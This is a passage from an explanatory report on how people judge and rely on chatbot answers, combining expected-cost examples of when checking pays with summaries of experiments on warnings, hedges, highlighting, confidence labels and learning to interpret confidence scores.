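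Chatbots can also help people detect false information. In a four-week study described in MIT Media Lab's *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, 67 people judged news headlines with images and were 21% more accurate at detecting fake news when a chatbot helped them. However, the underlying paper, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025), reports that by the fourth week they had become about 15% less accurate on new items they judged alone. The study was small and needs repeating, but it suggests that people can benefit from a model's answers while becoming worse at judging them.

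### Deciding whether to check an answer

A reader who can't tell whether an answer is right can often check it, at some cost in time or money. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how reliable the answer is and how much an error would cost. If $r$ is the probability that the answer is correct, $L$ the loss from acting on a wrong answer and $C$ the cost of checking, and if a check always finds the error, then checking pays when

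$$(1-r)\,L > C \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad r < 1 - \frac{C}{L}$$

Suppose that a wrong answer would cost 100 and a check costs 5. Checking then pays whenever the answer is less than 95% reliable.

| Reliability of the answer | Average loss without checking | Cost of checking | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 5 | Check |
| 95% | 5 | 5 | No difference |
| 97% | 3 | 5 | Don't check |

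Someone who believes that the answers are 97% reliable when they are 90% reliable will skip the check and lose 10 on average instead of 5. An overestimate of seven points is enough to reverse the choice, and the overestimates in the experiments were often much larger. Underestimating reliability does less harm in this example, because someone who checks answers that are 97% reliable gives up 5 to avoid an average loss of 3, a net loss of 2.

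When an error would do serious harm, a quick check is worthwhile at any realistic level of reliability. Looking up a case in a legal database takes minutes, and citing one that doesn't exist can damage the claim and the lawyer's career. If the loss were 10,000 and the check still cost 5, any answer less than 99.95% reliable would be worth checking. The solicitor in *Al-Haroun* didn't need an accurate estimate of the AI's reliability to know that he should look up the cases.

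The quality of the check also matters. If it finds only half of the errors, checking an answer that is 90% reliable costs 5 and leaves an average loss of 5, for a total of 10, the same as not checking. Asking the same chatbot again may find only half of the errors, or fewer, because a model can repeat its mistakes. A verification button like the one Liao and Sundar tested can lower the cost of a good check. If the cost fell from 5 to 2, the threshold would rise to 98%, and checking would be worthwhile even for the answers that are 97% reliable.

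A reader with good discrimination, meaning the ability to tell reliable answers from doubtful ones, can check only the doubtful ones. Suppose half of the answers are 99% reliable and the other half 81%, an average of 90%. Checking everything costs 5 per answer. Checking only the less reliable half would cost an average of 3 per answer: 2.5 for the checks and 0.5 for the rare errors in the other half.

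A reader who relies on a misleading cue may do worse than one who never checks. If the less reliable answers had longer explanations, and the reader took length as a sign of quality, they would check the more reliable half. On average, they would lose 2.5 to checking and 9.5 to unchecked errors. The total of 12 is more than the 10 they would lose by accepting every answer.

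## Whether showing uncertainty helps people rely on answers well

Showing uncertainty could help chatbot users tell which answers to check, which most of them have no way of doing. It works if people accept more of the right answers and reject more of the wrong ones, which researchers call appropriate reliance. Accepting a wrong answer (overreliance) does harm, but so does rejecting a right one. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted a chatbot more did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong, so lower trust alone doesn't mean that showing uncertainty has worked.

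### When a signal can help

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers and 10 are wrong. Acting on a wrong answer costs $100, and a check costs $10 and always finds the error. Accepting every answer and checking every answer both cost an average of $10 per answer. Now suppose the chatbot flags 25 answers as doubtful, including 7 of the 10 wrong ones. Checking only those lowers the average to $5.50, but small changes to the example remove the benefit.

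| Situation | Checks, per answer | Missed errors, per answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flags, reader accepts everything | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Flags on 25 answers, reader checks those | 2.5 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Flags on 25 answers at random, reader checks those | 2.5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Good flags, but reader doesn't see them as a reason to check | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Good flags, but a check costs 30 | 7.5 | 3 | 10.5 |

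Showing uncertainty helps people rely on answers well only if the signal distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, readers interpret it as intended, and acting on it takes little enough time and effort. Experiments with people can fail on any of these conditions, and a disappointing result is often better evidence about one of them than about showing uncertainty in general.

### A warning on every answer

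A warning that appears on every answer can only change how people treat answers in general, because it doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested such a warning with 400 people. Participants answered two hard logic questions from the US law school admission test, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers made the advice wrong about half the time. One group saw the advice with a line beginning "Remember to verify this information", another saw it with the model's less probable words highlighted, and a third saw an argument that implied the answer without stating it.

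The table covers cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

| Version of the advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| With a warning | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| With highlighting | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Answer only implied | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

The warning did surprisingly well, because people took less wrong advice and no less right advice. Its advantage was statistically significant (p = 0.04) on the main measure, which divides the first column by the second. But that ratio also rises when people follow less advice overall. Someone who took 10% of right advice and 5% of wrong advice would score 2, higher than any group here. With three interventions, two tasks and several measures, one significant result could also be due to chance.

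When people estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar, the second task, the warning's effect looked more like general caution. The share of people who almost completely adopted harmful advice fell from 32% to 21%, and the share who did so with helpful advice fell from 47% to 39%, though only the first drop was significant. No intervention made the final answers significantly more accurate on either task. On the logic questions, this is partly because rejecting wrong advice counted as a success even if the person kept a different wrong answer.

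Bo and colleagues expect a fixed warning to lose its effect as people get used to it, which matters because fixed warnings are the most common way released products show uncertainty. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) calls them ubiquitous on the major platforms and notes that users still accept wrong answers without much thought. The wording may make some difference. Respondents in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) disliked general statements like "AI can make mistakes" and preferred instructions such as "double-check for accuracy", though this preference doesn't show that they would follow the instructions.

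Some readers take a warning as a reason for trust. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), one participant said that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information. The study also reports that a banner at the top of the page had no more influence than no disclaimer (average ratings of 3.11 and 3.12). These ratings are hard to interpret because participants who saw no disclaimer had nothing to rate, so the participant's comment may be the more useful finding.

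### Hedged wording

A chatbot can also express doubt about particular answers in its own text. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, had 404 people answer eight yes-or-no medical questions using any resources they liked. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional search engine. The researchers based these answers on replies from Microsoft's Copilot in 2023, and four of the eight were right. One group saw the answers without hedges. For the other two, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or in impersonal form ("It's unclear, but it seems like").

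| Group | Same answer as the AI | Final answer correct | Willingness to use the AI (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58% | 74% | – |
| AI without hedges | 81% | 64% | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 75% | 73% | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 78% | 68% | 3.36 |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy, while the smaller effects of impersonal hedges could have been due to chance. This doesn't establish that "I'm not sure" works better than "It's unclear", because the two hedged groups didn't differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy. When hedged answers are compared with unhedged ones within each group, impersonal hedges lowered agreement more than first-person hedges did, by 14 points versus 6.

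The researchers added hedges regardless of whether the answers were right, so the hedges couldn't show people which answers were wrong. The gain in accuracy seems to have come from extra checking. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones. People without the AI reported searching for 93% of questions and got the most right, so the AI's answers apparently reduced checking, and the hedges restored a little of it.

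Random hedges could help here only because the AI was so often wrong. When it was right, a first-person hedge lowered people's accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2%. When it was wrong, the hedge raised their accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%. If those effects held for a better system, random first-person hedges would lower people's overall accuracy once the system was right more than about 74% of the time. For impersonal hedges, the threshold is about 57%. These thresholds are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis of eight questions. Still, many current systems would be well above them on everyday questions, so they would need hedges that appear mainly on wrong answers.

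Later research suggests that the effect of a hedge depends heavily on its form. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reviews recent experiments with hedges and highlighting, and concludes that only some types of uncertainty information help. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites a study by Xu and colleagues in which a medium level of uncertainty increased trust. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 102 of the 186 people who saw hedges thought the system was having trouble with that question, which is what a hedge should convey. A few thought it was trying to seem human or avoid liability, which would have given them less reason to check the answer.

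### Marking or removing doubtful passages

A hedge at the start of a long answer doesn't show which part is doubtful. Highlighting can, if it marks the right words. Bo and colleagues highlighted tokens by probability, using red for those below about 37% and pink for those below about 61%, but a low probability may only reflect a choice of wording. Participants knew what the colours meant but not how the researchers had chosen the words. They took less of both the correct and the incorrect advice than with the plain version, and rated the highlighted answers as less accurate and less helpful.

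*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* compared displays of uncertainty about single tokens, relations within an answer, and whole answers. The token display made people agree with the AI more often. The other two made people less confident in their own answers. The relation display also reduced internet searches and visits to the linked pages, so people seem to have used it as a substitute for checking.

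In *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025), 148 employees of one company each read four short ChatGPT-written biographies of little-known people. Human fact-checkers had already labelled every claim and found 43% false, so the signal about accuracy was close to perfect. Some participants saw the plain text, and others saw it with the false parts highlighted in orange or the true parts highlighted in blue. The remaining two groups saw text with the false parts removed or made vaguer, such as "moving to another country in the 1950s" instead of "moving to Paris in 1950". Everyone then judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and could open the Wikipedia page to check.

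| Version of the biography | Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | Correct judgements | Opened the Wikipedia page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.22 | 78% | 58% |
| False parts highlighted | 3.23 | 66% | 37% |
| True parts highlighted | 3.31 | 78% | 60% |
| False parts removed | 3.87 | 86% | 59% |
| False parts made vague | 3.87 | 90% | 56% |

Removing or blurring the false parts led to significantly better judgements than highlighting them in orange, but not significantly better than showing the plain text. Anyone who rejected the highlighted claims and accepted the rest would have got nearly every judgement right, yet the group shown the highlighting was right only two-thirds of the time. A signal that separates true claims from false ones well is evidently not enough if readers don't use it as intended. Some may have taken the orange as emphasis. The group also opened the Wikipedia page less often,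 though not significantly, and some may have thought the highlighting meant the claims had already been checked.

Do and Geyer recommend hiding doubtful content to build trust. In their experiment the extra trust was deserved, because the text no longer contained any claim that the fact-checkers had marked as false. A released system would have to estimate which claims are false and would miss some. About 36% of the trivia answers kept by the activation-based filter described earlier were wrong. Readers of text filtered this way would have no warning that it might still contain errors.

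### Confidence labels, percentages and sources

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, studied indicators that a chatbot could show beneath an answer. They began by interviewing eight AI users aged 16 to 29. All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what that meant. Some took a percentage as the probability that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

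The researchers then surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Of these, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health, compared with 59% for everyday matters such as recipes. But asking the chatbot for a confidence level was one of their least common ways of checking an answer. They more often searched online or looked at the sources.

The main experiment had 5,151 participants. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and the wrong answer about the drug was a serious error, giving a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. Some screenshots also showed, below or within the answer, a high or low confidence label, a more prominent bubble with the same label, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons,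 or source icons with a confident or doubtful sentence. The others had none of these. Participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot from 1 to 5. They then learned whether the answer was right and rated their trust again.

Answers shown with high confidence got an average accuracy rating of 3.77, and those shown with low confidence got 3.62. The averages for right and wrong answers were also 3.77 and 3.62, so the confidence shown affected ratings about as much as correctness did, and both effects were small. High confidence raised the ratings of both right and wrong answers, and the increase did not differ significantly between them. Among the types of indicator, simple labels produced the most initial trust and percentages the least, but this difference was also small.

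Once people knew whether the answer was right, the type of indicator made no detectable difference to their trust. Someone who knows an answer is wrong no longer needs a sign that it might be, so this result doesn't mean the indicators failed. Warren and colleagues also found that trust fell by an average of 0.57 after high confidence and 0.41 after low confidence, and they warn that confident errors are especially damaging. The larger fall may be partly due to trust starting higher.

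The experiment measured impressions of a single static picture, and nobody had to act on the answer, so it can't show whether a low percentage would have stopped someone from taking the wrong dose. *Engaging with AI* (2025) is more favourable, reporting that showing an AI's confidence in high-stakes decisions helped people follow it when it was right and rely on it less when it was wrong.

Sources let people check an answer, but only if they open them. One interviewee said she probably wouldn't when in a rush. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants who had the AI clicked a link for about a third of the questions, but said they had used the linked sources for about two-thirds. Some had apparently read only the titles. Interviewees preferred designs that show the relevant excerpt beside the claim, which would make checking easier without requiring the model to detect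 its own errors.

### How a calibrated number can mislead

Suppose a chatbot shows 90% beside each of 100 answers, and 90 are right. An error costs the reader $100 and a check costs $20, so checking is worthwhile when an answer is less than 80% reliable. Without the number, readers who guessed that each answer was 75% reliable would check them all and find the 10 errors. With the number, they check none. They lose an average of $10 per answer instead of $20, but they also trust each of the 10 wrong answers more than they would have without the number.

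Showing people only the average accuracy harms them when it hides differences between kinds of question, such as the neutral and leading prompts discussed earlier. Suppose the chatbot is right on 95% of 80 neutral prompts and 70% of 20 leading ones, for an average of 90%. People with leading questions should check the answers, but they see the 90% figure and don't, so they lose an average of 30 instead of the 20 they would lose by checking.

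Misreading the number can have the same effect. When an error would have serious consequences, even an answer that is 90% likely to be correct needs checking, but a reader who takes "90% confident" to mean "already verified" will skip the check.

This doesn't depend on percentages being more persuasive than words. Most of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred percentages because they seemed exact, but the experiment provides no evidence that exactness itself increased trust.

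Miscalibrated confidence levels may even help. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a 2022 study in which people made more accurate final decisions when AI models were presented as more confident than they were. This could happen if people give too little weight to an adviser who knows more than they do. Overstating confidence would backfire with a poor adviser, and it could stop working once people learned to discount the exaggeration.

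### Learning what a confidence score means

People can learn to discount exaggerated confidence fairly quickly under the right conditions. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of moving dots, followed by an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether their judgement was correct. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time in every group, but its typical confidence differed between groups.

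| Group | Typical confidence, AI right → AI wrong | Participants' accuracy, first 10 trials | Last 10 of 50 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% → 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% → 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% → 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% → 73% | 42% | 69% |

By the end, the overconfident and underconfident scores were as useful to people as the standard ones. This fits the point that discrimination matters more than the average level of confidence, provided readers have a chance to learn the scale. The reversed scores contained just as much information, but 44% of the people who saw them never learned to use them well, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups.

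Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula for the accuracy $v$ that a person infers from a stated confidence $c$:

$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The number $b$ is the person's general trust in the AI, and $w$ is how strongly they respond to its confidence. A person who takes every score at face value has $b = 0$ and $w = 1$. The estimated starting averages were $b = 0.60$ and $w = 0.69$, so people initially read 90% confidence as about 89% accuracy but gave lower scores too much credit, reading 50% as 65% and 10% as 29%. After each trial, the model adjusts both numbers based on the gap between the person's expectation and the result. People needed a negative $w$ to use reversed scores. Those who succeeded reached an average of −2.15, while the rest ended near zero, treating the confidence as uninformative.

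Learning was easier in this task than it would be with a chatbot. A perfect observer could have told right answers from wrong ones 97% of the time from the confidence alone, much more often than most language models' confidence scores allow. Participants also saw 50 similar decisions in about nine minutes and got feedback after each one.

Feedback on whether answers were right probably matters a great deal. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared two versions of an experiment in which people discussed questions with an assistant. When participants got feedback after each conversation, their reliance on the assistant's advice changed as the feedback accumulated. In the version without feedback, for which the researchers recruited 144 students, reliance did not change systematically from trial to trial, although some evidence suggested that people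 could still sense how accurate the assistant was. Chatbot users seldom get such regular feedback, so they could go on misreading a confidence score for years.
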